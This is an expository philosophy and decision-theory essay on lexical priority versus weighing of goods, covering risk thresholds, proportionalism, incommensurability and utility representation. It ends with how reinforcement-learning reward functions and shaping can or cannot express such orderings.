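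If any chance of a masterpiece is enough for the priority to apply, all charity should go to art, because training almost anyone has some chance of producing one. If certainty is required, the priority never applies, because nobody is certain in advance that a gift will produce a masterpiece. Suppose instead that the threshold is 5 percent, and that two artists each have a 4 percent chance. A gift to either one falls below the threshold, so enough help for the poor outweighs it. Together the gifts have a 7.8 percent chance of producing a masterpiece, so no amount of help for the poor outweighs the pair, even though making either gift alone would be a mistake.

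Koons suggests that it is always rational to choose more harmony with God, whatever the loss in one other value. Anyone who accepts this has to choose between the same three answers, because they need to know whether a tiny chance of more harmony with God is enough to justify the loss.

### Replies to the argument from risk

A defender might apply the threshold to a person's choices taken together. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials. Suppose a country may run at most a 1 percent risk of punishing an innocent person, and its courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. After a million convictions, they will have punished ten innocent people on average. A limit on the total risk would therefore forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large country.

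Aboodi, Borer and Enoch propose a separate limit on the risk to each person who might be wronged. You may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 6 percent risk of being shot while innocent. Huemer objects that this limit can favour mass killing. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shooting but allows the soldier to destroy a city, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10 percent.

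In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) looks for a better way to decide which risks we may ignore. His example is the view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. Most people would still drive to a pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers, despite a tiny risk of a fatal accident. A natural explanation is that we may ignore any risk below a certain probability, say one in five million.

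Smith shows that such a threshold is unstable. Imagine that a friend takes one of ten million identical pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. If we count getting any poisoned pill as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. If we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and we may ignore them all. If we also count every harmless pill separately, every outcome falls below the threshold and nothing is left to base the decision on.

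Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal rather than those that are merely improbable. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal accident on a short trip, something must explain it, such as a brake failure. Picking a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, however many pills there are and however we divide up the outcomes. This removes the instability and fits how many people think about everyday risks. But it seems to imply that we may not give someone a pill even if only one in a trillion is poisoned, while we may take a drive that is far more likely to kill someone.

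Ceilings on value deal with risk more smoothly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives, however many, is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. An action certain to kill an innocent person is then never justified, but one with a risk of up to 10 percent can be if it saves enough lives. However, saving further lives adds almost no value near the ceiling, so someone close to it would refuse even a small risk to save millions more. Setting a ceiling also means giving up strict lexical priority, because a large gain in the lower good can justify a small risk to the higher one.

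A defender of strict priority can instead accept that tiny chances govern every choice. The resulting life might look fairly ordinary, since sleep, money and company all affect a person's chances of becoming wiser or more virtuous. But the person would have to choose between two restaurants by guessing which was more likely to improve her character, even if only by a billionth, and the taste of the food would matter only if she judged the chances equal.

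Huemer recommends dropping lexical priority and giving every reason a finite weight, multiplied by the probability that it applies. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a friend then counts a billionth as much as the certain loss. A friendship can still be worth an enormous amount of money, but only a finite amount.

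## The case for weighing goods and the objections to it

Huemer recommends giving every good a finite weight, which means adding together goods as different as friendship and money. Anyone who does this has to explain how the addition works and where the weights come from.

### The additive model

In the additive model, a person scores an option on each good, multiplies each score by that good's weight, and adds up the results. Suppose someone gives friendship a weight of 3, knowledge 2 and play 1, and scores two job offers out of ten on each good. One job is near old friends and scores 8 for friendship, 4 for knowledge and 5 for play, for a total of 24 + 8 + 5 = 37. The other scores 5, 9 and 6, for a total of 15 + 18 + 6 = 39. The second job ranks higher, although friendship has the largest weight and the first job offers more of it.

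The model works only if the rate at which a person would trade one good for another does not depend on how much she has of a third. When two options contain the same amount of the third good, that good adds the same number to both totals, so it cannot change which total is larger.

This condition plausibly holds for concerts, country walks and knowledge of Spanish. Someone who would give up two walks for a concert would presumably do so whether or not she had learned Spanish. The condition fails for concerts, walks and hearing, because if she went deaf she might not give up even one walk for a concert. No set of weights fits both preferences, since a concert adds the same amount to a weighted sum whether or not she can hear it. Failures like this may be common. Koons, following the philosopher G. E. Moore, holds that the relative importance of two values can depend on which other values are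 present.

We can sometimes repair the model by describing the goods differently, for example by scoring the enjoyment of music instead of the number of concerts. But each repair merges goods that the model was supposed to score separately. If the worth of every good depended on all the others, we could only score a life as a whole.

An additive model can have a fixed rate of exchange or one that changes with the amounts. If the student in the earlier example maximised 3s + 2m, an hour of study would always be worth one and a half units of money. The student would then study all ten hours at the original pay, and none if the pay tripled. The formula 3√s + 2√m is also additive, but its rate changes. With nine hours of study and one unit of money, a little more study is worth half a unit of money per hour. With one hour of study and nine units of money, it is worth four and a half. A changing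 rate is closer to how people value things. Koons observes that the tenth hour of play in a day is worth much less than the first hour of work, and the tenth hour of work much less than the first hour of play.

### Reasons to weigh

People regularly give up some of one good for more of another. Shea mentions the COVID-19 pandemic, when families and governments had to balance protection from infection against schooling, work, worship and the company of friends. Few people thought that any of these should take priority no matter how much of the others was lost. Such choices are good evidence that people compare goods, but weaker evidence that they use a scale, since a person can settle on an acceptable compromise without assigning any numbers.

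Weights also let every good affect the decision. Under strict lexical priority, lower goods matter only in ties, which hardly ever occur. Vacek (1985), in *Proportionalism*, objects to attending to welfare only after moral values have been taken care of. He agrees that a rich world in which nobody was honest would not be better, but he thinks the same of a society so rigid that nobody was tempted to lie or wanted to improve their material condition.

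Finally, weights let us count a small risk in proportion to its probability. If we multiply values by probabilities, the two gifts to artists in Huemer's example are worth 4 percent of a masterpiece each and 8 percent together, so it makes no difference whether the donor considers them separately or together.

### Proportionalism

Some Catholic theologians developed their own account of weighing from the doctrine of double effect, which concerns acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. One of its conditions is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, this usually means the benefit must be large enough to offset the harm.

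Cavanaugh (1995) traces proportionalism to an article by the German Jesuit Peter Knauer, published in French in 1965 and in English as *The Hermeneutic Function of the Principle of Double Effect* (1967). Knauer, Richard McCormick (an American Jesuit) and Louis Janssens (a Belgian theologian) made proportionate reason the main test of an act that causes harm. They held that the act is right if there is such a reason. Proportionalists thought they were recovering Aquinas's view, but Kaczor (1998) argues in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer* that they were extending the Jesuit textbooks of later centuries.

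Proportionalists describe harms such as death, pain and deception as "premoral" evils, or "ontic" evils in Janssens's term. These are real losses that nobody should want for their own sake, but whether causing one is morally wrong depends on the whole act, including its intention and circumstances. Vacek's examples include donating an organ, which harms the donor's health for another person's sake, and lying to a murderer, which is less than perfectly honest but good on the whole. Aquinas removes sinful options before any ranking, whereas Vacek wants everything considered together from the start.

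Vacek's criterion is that a right act realises at least as great a balance of good over evil as any alternative. He denies that values add up "like dollars and cents", although the criterion sounds like a sum, and he regrets that proportionalists use metaphors of quantity. He admits that the proportionalists' theory of value is underdeveloped. Strictly, the criterion requires only that no alternative be better, which a person can know without a unit for measuring value. The same is true of the norm that Hallett, in *Greater Good*, calls Value Maximization. Vacek also endorses McCormick's view that a person may either throw himself on a grenade to save others or run away, which is hard to reconcile with the criterion if the sacrifice would do more good.

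McCormick later offered a test that relies even less on a scale. A reason is proportionate only if the act will not undermine the value it is meant to serve. Vacek thinks executing an innocent man to protect law and order fails this test because it destroys respect for law. The test requires predicting what the act will do to one good, not exchanging that good for another. But a lie told to save a life damages a different good from the one it serves. To cover such cases, McCormick held that the basic goods are associated, so that harming one can undermine others. Vacek is unconvinced that this must always happen, and *Richard McCormick and Proportionate Reason* (1985) finds too little argument for the undermining principle itself.

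McCormick also said that in a conflict we should choose the lesser evil, because the only alternative is to choose the greater. Grisez, who quotes this in *Christian Moral Principles*, denies that these are the only two options. He considers parents who cannot save their children in a disaster and stay to die with them instead of improving their own chances of survival. If neither course is the lesser evil, the parents have not chosen the greater one. McCormick's rule therefore works only if the evils can be compared, though they don't have to be measured in a common unit.

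### The argument that goods have no common unit

Grisez, Boyle and Finnis argue in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (1987) that the basic goods cannot have a common measure. If they had one, they would either be the same kind of thing, and so not be distinct basic goods, or reduce to something more fundamental that measured them all. In the second case they would not be basic, because a basic good is a reason for acting that needs no further reason.

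A defender of weights might reply that people create a unit by trading. A market puts prices on bread and haircuts without making them the same kind of thing. Grisez and colleagues can partly accept this, since their theory, as Koons notes, lets each person adopt a private scale. But such weights only record what a person has decided, so they cannot be used to show that she has decided badly. The argument counts against the view that the goods themselves fix the weights.

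Grisez and colleagues go further and conclude that no basic good can meaningfully be called better than another. That conclusion does not follow from the lack of a unit. They also hold that particular options are incommensurable even when the same good is at stake, because a beach holiday, for example, has attractions that a mountain holiday lacks. They admit that their earlier work sometimes confused this claim with the one about basic goods. In almost any choice, one option has attractions that the other lacks, but one can still be better.

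### The traditional Thomist objection

Traditional Thomists object less to comparing goods than to giving the highest good a finite weight. If each additional hour of chess adds the same value, enough hours will outweigh a year of friendship with God, however large the finite weight of that friendship. Capping the total value of chess would prevent this, but the result would no longer be a weighted ranking in the sense used here.

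Benedict Ashley and Kevin O'Rourke, whom Vacek quotes, complain that utilitarians treat human values as "quantitatively comparable items" and neglect the hierarchical structure of the person. Vacek says that proportionalists should agree and should judge an act by what it contributes to the whole person. But he allows a gain to the whole to compensate for a loss in any part.

Ordering to a higher end also conflicts with the additive model's main condition. Aquinas thinks the same fortune is good for someone who uses it well and bad for someone it makes greedy. So how much leisure a person should give up for a larger income depends on a third good, virtue. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because in a sum the fortune adds the same amount whatever its owner's character.

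### Chang on comparing without a unit

Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, accepts that many goods lack a common unit but holds that we can still compare them in a particular respect, which Chang calls a covering value. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it cannot simply be greater. Justice and mercy plausibly share no unit, yet justice may be better for keeping a state secure and legitimate, and mercy for being godly. Giving a bonus to Oxfam can be morally better than spending it on a car, even if nobody can say by how many units.

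Chang's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject also argues that a difference in kind does not by itself make two things incomparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, even though music and painting are as different in this case as they are when we compare Mozart with Michelangelo. Chang then imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small improvement could make a painter incomparable with Mozart, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. The comparison with Talentlessi is more convincing than the series, because someone could reply to the series that comparability fades gradually, as it does when we ask which of two men with similar hair is balder.

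Chang's argument about friendship and money helps answer the Thomist objection. Joseph Raz argues that refusing to compare a friendship with money is part of being a friend. Chang replies that the norm against selling one's friends depends on the judgment that friendship is worth more, so it cannot show that friendship and money are incomparable. And a person who judges a friendship better than a sum of money is not committed to an exchange rate for larger sums.

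When goods are compared without a common unit, it does not automatically follow that enough of a lower good would outweigh the highest one, but this may still be true. The series argument against lexical priority applies here too. To protect the highest good, a person has to refuse some step in a series of small trades, or find a step where neither option is better.

Shea suggests well-being as the covering value for the basic goods. A new natural law theorist could object that well-being is only a name for the list of basic goods, and so cannot rank them. But Finnis says that reason directs people towards integral human fulfilment, a harmony of all the goods. Koons argues that this requires comparisons, because a person may have to give up some of one good for a better balanced life. If a person can rationally prefer one combination of goods to another on these grounds, the goods are not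 always incomparable.

### How much weighing survives

Without a common unit, we can mostly compare goods only in particular cases. Chang thinks that happiness might contribute more to a good life than the pleasure of eating, but that the best meal of a lifetime might contribute more than the happiness of a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance. A general ranking of goods therefore does not settle every choice between instances of them. Koons adds that one combination of goods can be better than another even when we cannot rank the goods separately.

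Koons defends "limited comparability", the view that we can rank many pairs of options but not all of them. He finds comparison easiest when one good is nearly perfect and the other is marginal. For example, he ranks a life with some excellence above a life of deliberate mediocrity, even if the second includes a few activities done slightly better than in the first. He is less sure how to rank a life spent only on what a person does excellently against one that mixes excellence with mediocre pursuits. He says the two are arguably incomparable, though he leans towards calling the mixed life better.

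He has a further reason not to expect a complete ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can always turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few plausible conditions. Koons considers an argument that applies this theorem to goods by treating each good as a voter for whichever option has more of it. The theorem then implies that if a complete ranking meets the other conditions and ignores how much more of each good an option has, one good must decide the order whenever the options differ on it. Lexical priority gives the highest good this same precedence. Koons replies that the theorem is at most an argument against ranking every option, and that we can avoid its conclusion by letting the size of gains and losses count, even roughly.

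Rough sizes also help with decisions under risk, where the lack of a unit of value causes the most trouble. Chang says that without a unit, expected utility theory, which multiplies values by probabilities, is at best a crude guide. Koons describes a position between a mere order and a full measure, in which a person can also tell which of two differences in value is larger. Suppose a child has a fever on the evening of a family dinner. If the illness is serious, going to the hospital is much better than going to the dinner. If it is harmless, the dinner is slightly better. If the two are equally likely, the parent should choose the hospital, because its advantage in the first case is larger than the dinner's advantage in the second.

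If the illness is serious in only one case in a hundred, the parent would need to know more than which difference is larger. They would need to judge whether the hospital matters more than ninety-nine times as much in the serious case as the dinner does in the harmless one. Someone who could compare every difference across a finely graded range of options could usually mark off equal steps and so create a unit of measurement. Without such a unit, the parent may still judge well but has no calculation to check the judgment against.

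## Which structures a utility function can represent

Economists usually assume that a person's preferences can be written as a utility function, a rule that gives each option a real number, with higher numbers for preferred options. A weighted ranking fits this form automatically. Lexical priority often does not, and ordering to a higher end fits only in part.

### What the numbers mean

A weighted ranking is a utility function by construction, because each option's total is its utility. The student in the earlier example maximises the utility function 3√s + 2√m.

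According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a preference over finitely many options has a utility function as long as it is transitive and the person can compare any two options (completeness). Such a function is "ordinal", which means that its numbers show only the order of the options. If we squared all the student's totals, she would make the same choices, so a score of 10 does not make a day twice as good as one that scores 5.

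A utility function can represent only complete preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Someone who finds careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist incomparable therefore has no utility function that covers both. Koons accepts a good deal of weighing between goods but holds that their comparability is limited, which rules out a single utility function for all of them.

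Weighted sums with fixed rates of exchange are only a small class of utility functions. Suppose someone can have ten units of friendship and no knowledge, ten of knowledge and no friendship, or four of each. Whatever the weights, one of the lopsided plans has the highest total, because the balanced plan scores at most eight times the larger weight. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, met this problem when planning routes for robots. They tried 101 pairs of weights on a route's length and on a penalty for crossing a certain area. In one test the routes fell into two clusters, one for each objective, with no compromises between them. A utility function can avoid this if its rate of exchange changes with the amounts. If we add the square roots of the two goods, the balanced plan scores 4 and each lopsided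 plan about 3.2.

### Debreu's proof

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function can represent lexical priority when the goods vary continuously. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) traces the standard textbook example to him. Let h be the amount of the higher good and l the amount of the lower, and suppose some utility function assigns a number to every pair (h, l).

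1. At any level of the higher good, say h = 2, the option (2, 1) is better than (2, 0), so it has a higher number. The two numbers mark off an interval on the number line.

2. Every other level of h has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Even the worse option at a higher level beats the better option at a lower level, as (2.001, 0) beats (2, 1).

3. Every interval, however short, contains a rational number, which is a ratio of two whole numbers. If we pick one from each interval, every level of h gets a different rational number.

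4. There are too few rational numbers for this. We can arrange all of them in a list with a first, a second and so on. No list contains every real number, because we can always write a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. The levels of h are real numbers, so we cannot list them all. But if each had its own rational number, the list of rationals would give us a list of the levels. The utility function we assumed therefore cannot exist.

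This argument uses only two amounts of the lower good, 0 and 1, so a single yes-or-no tie-breaker is enough to rule out a utility function. For example, no utility function can represent the preferences of someone who ranks days by the exact length of time spent studying and prefers a window seat when the times are equal.

Banerjee shows that the difficulty also arises for people who rank no single good first. Suppose someone compares options by the total of two goods and, if the totals tie, prefers the more even division. No utility function can represent this ranking either, although the two goods trade one for one whenever the totals differ. The difficulty arises because the tie-breaker operates at too many levels, so we should not treat Debreu's result as evidence that a higher good is vastly more valuable than a lower one.

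### When a large weight gives the lexical order

Suppose instead that both goods come in whole units and that l runs from 0 to 100. Then the function 101h + l gives the lexical order exactly, because one more unit of h adds 101 and l can add at most 100. For example, (3, 0) scores 303 and (2, 100) scores 302. If h also runs from 0 to 100, a third good ranked above both could have a weight of 101², or 10,201. Razzaq and colleagues state the general formula, in which each good's weight is greater than the most that all the goods below it can add together.

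The higher good has to come in steps. If half units were possible, (2.5, 100) would score 352.5 and beat (3, 0), although lexical priority ranks (3, 0) higher. The lower good can vary continuously and needs no upper limit. The function h + l/(l + 1) also gives the lexical order when h comes in whole units, because the second term never reaches 1.

A required minimum is a good with only two levels, met and not met. A utility function can therefore represent the preferences of a student who must study for at least two hours and, once that is done, wants as much money as possible. So the form of lexical priority that satisfies Rawls's condition is also easy to express as a single number.

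More generally, *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) notes that a utility function exists whenever we can put the options in a list. We can number them one at a time, placing each new option's number between those of its neighbours in the preference order. This is always possible because there is another number between any two.

Ignoring small differences in the higher good also makes it come in steps, but this can produce circular preferences. Suppose a student prefers the plan with more study, but decides by pay when the difference in study is less than an hour. Plan A offers 5 hours of study and 20 units of pay, plan B 5.6 hours and 10 units, and plan C 6.2 hours and no pay. She prefers A to B and B to C for the pay, but C to A for the study. No utility function can represent these preferences. She might also pay a little to swap A for C, then swap C for B and B for A, ending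 up with her original plan and less money.

Razzaq and colleagues avoid the circle by comparing every route with the best one available. They allow a tolerance because routes sampled from a continuous range almost never tie exactly, so a strict lexical rule would ignore the second cost. By their method, the student would keep the plans within an hour of C, the best for study, and choose B for its pay. If C were withdrawn, B would become the best for study, A would be within an hour of it, and she would choose A. Removing a plan she would not have chosen changes her choice, so no single utility function gives both results.

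### The continuity axiom

The large weight on h reproduces the lexical ranking only when people know what each option will bring. Suppose a gamble offers a sure unit of l in exchange for a 1-in-200 chance of losing a unit of h. Someone who maximises the expected value of 101h + l accepts, because the expected loss is 101/200, which is less than the gain of 1. A lexical ranker who compares gambles by their average amount of h refuses. For a hundred sure units of l, the maximiser would even accept a 99 percent chance of losing the unit of h, because the expected loss is only 0.99 × 101 = 99.99.

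A larger weight on h lowers the acceptable risk of losing h, but not to zero. With a weight of a million, a guaranteed unit of l still outweighs any chance below one in a million of losing a unit of h.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that no other choice of numbers would help, because a person's preferences among gambles maximise expected utility only if they meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that the preference between two gambles not depend on what they have in common. The fourth, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

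A lexical ranker's preferences violate continuity. Let A be one unit of each good, B one unit of the higher good alone, and C nothing. Any gamble between A and C with some chance of C offers less of the higher good on average than B does, so it is worse than B. With no chance of C, the gamble gives A for certain, which is better than B. No probability therefore makes the gamble exactly as good as B. Numbers can put the three outcomes in the right order, but no such numbers also rank the gambles correctly.

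Many people doubt the axiom for reasons that have nothing to do with hierarchies of goods. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the question of whether anyone would accept a small enough chance of death for $10. Many people say no, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, at a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Stefánsson replies in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that even if people take such risks, it doesn't follow that refusing them would be irrational.

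Rejecting the axiom only for catastrophes is harder than it looks. Stefánsson considers someone who wants the highest possible lifetime income, where the possible incomes run from zero to a fortune in small steps. If the axiom holds for any three neighbouring incomes, this person would exchange the second-highest income for some gamble between the highest and the third-highest. Suppose also that a better chance of winning can always make up for a slightly lower losing prize. We can then lower the losing prize step by step to zero, so the person must accept some risk of having no income for the smallest possible raise.

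To avoid this, the person has to say that at some step no improvement in the odds is enough. Stefánsson shows that the person can do so consistently by putting that step where outcomes become catastrophic. The person can still accept a small risk of catastrophe in return for a large enough gain. But this raises the same difficulty as in the series argument against lexical priority, because the incomes on either side of the step differ only slightly.

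### Lists of numbers compared in order

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) reports the criticism that economists assume continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour. It also describes a construction by the mathematician Hausner that drops continuity and keeps the other conditions. Each gamble gets a list of expected utilities instead of a single one, and we compare the lists lexically, starting with the first number.

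Their main example, from the economist John Chipman, is an investor who wants above all to avoid ruin. The first utility is 0 for ruin and 1 for anything else. The second is the investor's wealth, with ruin counting as −1. A safe investment worth 2 gets the list (1, 2). A gamble with a 1 percent chance of ruin and a 99 percent chance of 10 gets (0.99, 9.89). The investor chooses the safe investment because 1 is greater than 0.99, and would refuse the gamble no matter how large the prize.

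Blume and colleagues show that with n possible outcomes, the list never needs more than n − 1 numbers. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the levels from the preferences by sorting the intervals between better and worse options into classes.

We can also keep a single number if we allow infinitely large ones. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes utilities of this kind. If we replace 101 with an infinitely large number ω, the formula becomes ωh + l. A 1-in-200 chance of losing a unit of h then lowers expected utility by ω/200, which is still infinitely large, so no finite amount of l makes up for it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz objected that if a higher pleasure had infinite value, two could hardly be better than one. The objection does not apply to these number systems, because 2ω is greater than ω in them.

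Hausner's lists therefore represent lexical priority accurately under risk, but tiny chances still decide nearly every choice.

### Ordering to a higher end as a function

The student who earns money only in order to study ranks plans by s × min(1, m/3), where s is hours of study and m is money. This is a utility function, but the goods in it interact. Without money for food, another hour of study adds no utility, while with three units of money it adds one unit. In a weighted sum, an hour of study adds the same amount whatever the student earns.

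As long as the student has some of each good, a change of scale can hide the interaction between study and money. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the utilities matters, so we can replace each utility with its logarithm. This turns the product into the sum log s + log min(1, m/3). The student then appears to value study and money separately and to lose interest in money after the third unit.

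The interaction reappears under risk. Suppose the student wants as many well-fed hours of study as possible on average, and has to choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Average well-fed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 6 hours, 3 units of money | 2 hours, 1 unit | 3⅓ |
| Second gamble | 6 hours, 1 unit of money | 2 hours, 3 units | 2 |

Both gambles offer an even chance of six hours of study or two, and an even chance of three units of money or one. Anyone who adds up separate values for study and money must therefore be indifferent between the gambles. The student prefers the first because it provides more money when there is more study to support.

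Some orderings have no additive form even when outcomes are certain. Suppose each hour of class costs one unit of money, so that a student with s hours set aside for study and m units of money gets min(s, m) hours of class. A third hour set aside for study is then useless if the student has two units of money, but worth having if the student has three. No sum can represent this, because the third hour would have to add the same amount in both cases.

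An interaction term also lets a utility function represent Aquinas's view that the same fortune is good for a virtuous person and bad for a greedy one, which a weighted sum cannot do. Let v be a person's virtue, from 0 to 1, and m the size of the fortune. In the function 10v + m(2v − 1), the fortune adds to the total if v is above one half and subtracts from it if v is below. A function can also rise with the dose of a medicine until the dose is right for the patient, then fall. Utility functions can therefore represent the Thomist rule that the higher good sets the measure of the lower, as far as the rule affects what people choose.

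### The same choices for different reasons

A Thomist may object that such a function leaves out why the person wants the lower good. The function min(s, m) supports this objection. Let m now stand for hours of paid work. A student works to pay for classes, and each hour of class costs an hour's pay. A tutor studies to earn money, and can give a paid lesson only after an hour of preparation. The student gets min(s, m) hours of class, and the tutor gives min(s, m) paid lessons. They rank every combination of study and work the same way, so the function doesn't show which good each person wants for the sake of the other.

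One reply is that hours of study and work are too coarse a description of what these people care about. In Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, a person has utilities for outcomes, which are the things that ultimately matter to her, and acts are worth choosing only for the outcomes they may lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that outcomes must therefore include everything that affects how good they are. If we describe outcomes by understanding gained and money left to spend, the student's utility depends only on understanding and the tutor's only on money. Their preferences then differ over a gift of money that cannot pay for classes, which the tutor wants and the student does not care about.

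This reply succeeds for purely instrumental goods. The student values work only for the understanding she expects it to bring, so if classes became free, she would no longer have a reason to work. But the utility function alone does not identify her ends. We also have to know which features of an outcome matter to her and how she believes she can get them.

Finer descriptions of outcomes create a problem in Savage's theory, because it requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to circumstances, including impossible ones. In the encyclopedia's example, a person whose outcomes include "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" must also consider an act that leads to this outcome when the weather is cold. Similarly, the student would have to consider an act that has her attending this year's classes even if the college has closed.

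The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided these impossible acts by treating both acts and outcomes as propositions. In his theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that earning money is worth 10 to the student if she goes on to study and nothing if she does not. If there is an 80 percent chance that she will study, earning is worth 8. We could work out the value of studying in the same way, from what it may lead to, and continue as far as we liked. The theory can therefore describe long chains of ends, but it does not require a final one, whereas Aquinas argued that desire must stop at a final end.

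Subordinate ends are harder to represent. Suppose a violinist loves playing and also finds that it helps her study philosophy. Her utility is k + v/2, where k is her understanding of philosophy and v is the number of hours she plays. If an hour of playing adds a quarter of a unit to her understanding, it is worth three quarters of a unit in total: half a unit from the music and a quarter from the philosophy. In a week when playing does not help her study, an hour is worth only half a unit. The finer description therefore works for a good that a person wants both for itself and for what it produces.

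But a good can serve a higher one without producing it. On Lear's reading of Aristotle, it does so by resembling the higher good. Suppose our violinist loves music for itself, but only because she finds in it something of the order she looks for in philosophy. A second violinist loves music independently of philosophy. Both have the utility k + v/2, so they would give up the same amount of playing for the same gain in understanding. But if both lost interest in philosophy, only the first would care less about music. Removing k from the formula leaves v/2, which would then be correct only for the second. A utility function describes a person's preferences but does not determine how one of them would change if another did.

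We could try to separate them by making the outcomes even more specific, so that playing while one cares about philosophy and playing after one has stopped caring are different outcomes. If the first violinist now ranks the second outcome low, her utility function will differ from the other violinist's. But her present ranking may not match how she would feel later. She might be glad now that she would still have music if philosophy ever bored her, and then find that music bored her too.

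Aquinas claims this kind of dependence for every lesser good when he says that such goods attract people only because the ultimate end attracts them first. He also thinks everyone always wants their own fulfilment. If he is right about that, we cannot test the dependence by seeing what people choose without this desire, because nobody ever lacks it.

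## Which structures reward functions and learned reward models can represent

A utility function describes preferences that someone already has, whereas in reinforcement learning programmers use numbers to produce behaviour. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment that moves from one state to another, partly in response to what the agent does. After each step the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and over many trials the agent learns one that collects as much reward as possible on average. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later.

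### Reward and value

The reward function assigns a reward to each step, and the value function assigns a value to each state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines a state's value as the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy.

In an example environment with three states, the agent is broke, paid or in class. The only reward is 10 for entering the class, which ends the trial. A broke agent can idle, or work and become paid. A paid agent can enter the class or keep working.

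Under the best policy, being paid has a value of 10 and being broke a value of 9. Earning money brings no reward, but the agent still works, because idling for a step before working would be worth only 8.1. If the college closed, being paid would have no value. An instrumental good therefore needs no reward of its own, because the value function supplies its worth.

Rewarding work can do harm. If the programmer adds a reward of 2 for each step of work, an agent that works forever collects a discounted total of 20, so it never enters the class. It behaves like the person Aquinas describes, who treats riches as an end and wants them without limit. Any reward above 1 per step has this effect, because delaying the class by one step lowers its discounted value by 1.

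With a reward of 0.5 for work, the agent works once and then enters the class. Being broke now has a value of 9.5, of which 0.5 comes from the work itself and 9 from the class. Like a subordinate end, work then has worth both in itself and because it leads to the class.

### Rewarding progress

Agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long series of steps. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe way to reward progress, called potential-based shaping. The programmer gives each state a number called its potential. Each step then earns an extra reward equal to the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one.

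Suppose being paid has a potential of 5 and the other states have none. Becoming paid now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and entering the class earns 10 − 5 = 5. The total from the broke state is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. An agent that keeps working after it is paid loses half a point at each step, so it has no reason to hoard. The extra rewards cancel along any route, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one.

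Shaping also limits what we can learn about an agent's ends from its rewards. In the shaped version, the agent is rewarded directly for earning money, yet it behaves exactly as it did when money was only a means. The examples of the student who worked to pay for classes and the tutor who studied to earn money showed the same problem for utility functions.

### When one reward can replace several

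Skalse and Abate consider tasks with several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by the average total they earn on each. They prove that a single reward function based on the current state and action alone can reproduce this ranking only if the rule amounts to adding up the rewards with fixed weights.

This is because a policy's average total is itself a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weight is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions discounted. The average total of any step-by-step reward is therefore linear in these frequencies, and a rule that combines several totals can match it only if the rule is linear too. The theorem rules out several familiar ways of ranking policies, except in special cases where the rule has little or nothing to combine.

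| Rule for ranking policies | When a single reward can still express it |
|---|---|
| Lexical: compare totals on the higher reward, and use the lower one to break ties | All the rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
| Max-min: prefer the policy whose worst total is highest | One reward never has a higher total than any of the others |
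| Count how many rewards reach a set threshold | No threshold separates one policy from another |
| Reach a threshold on one reward, then maximise another | Every policy reaches the threshold, no policy exceeds it, or both rewards rank policies alike |

The proof for the lexical rule starts by supposing that a single reward ranks policies by study first and money second. Such a reward would never favour a policy that yields less study. But Skalse and others had shown that if two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite ways, they rank all policies identically, unless one of them is indifferent between all policies. The single reward would therefore rank policies by study alone and could not use money to break a tie.

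A large enough weight on the higher good reproduces the lexical order when that good comes in whole units and outcomes are certain. This fails when policies are ranked by their average totals, because a policy can achieve an outcome with any probability, so the average amounts of the higher good can differ by less than one unit.

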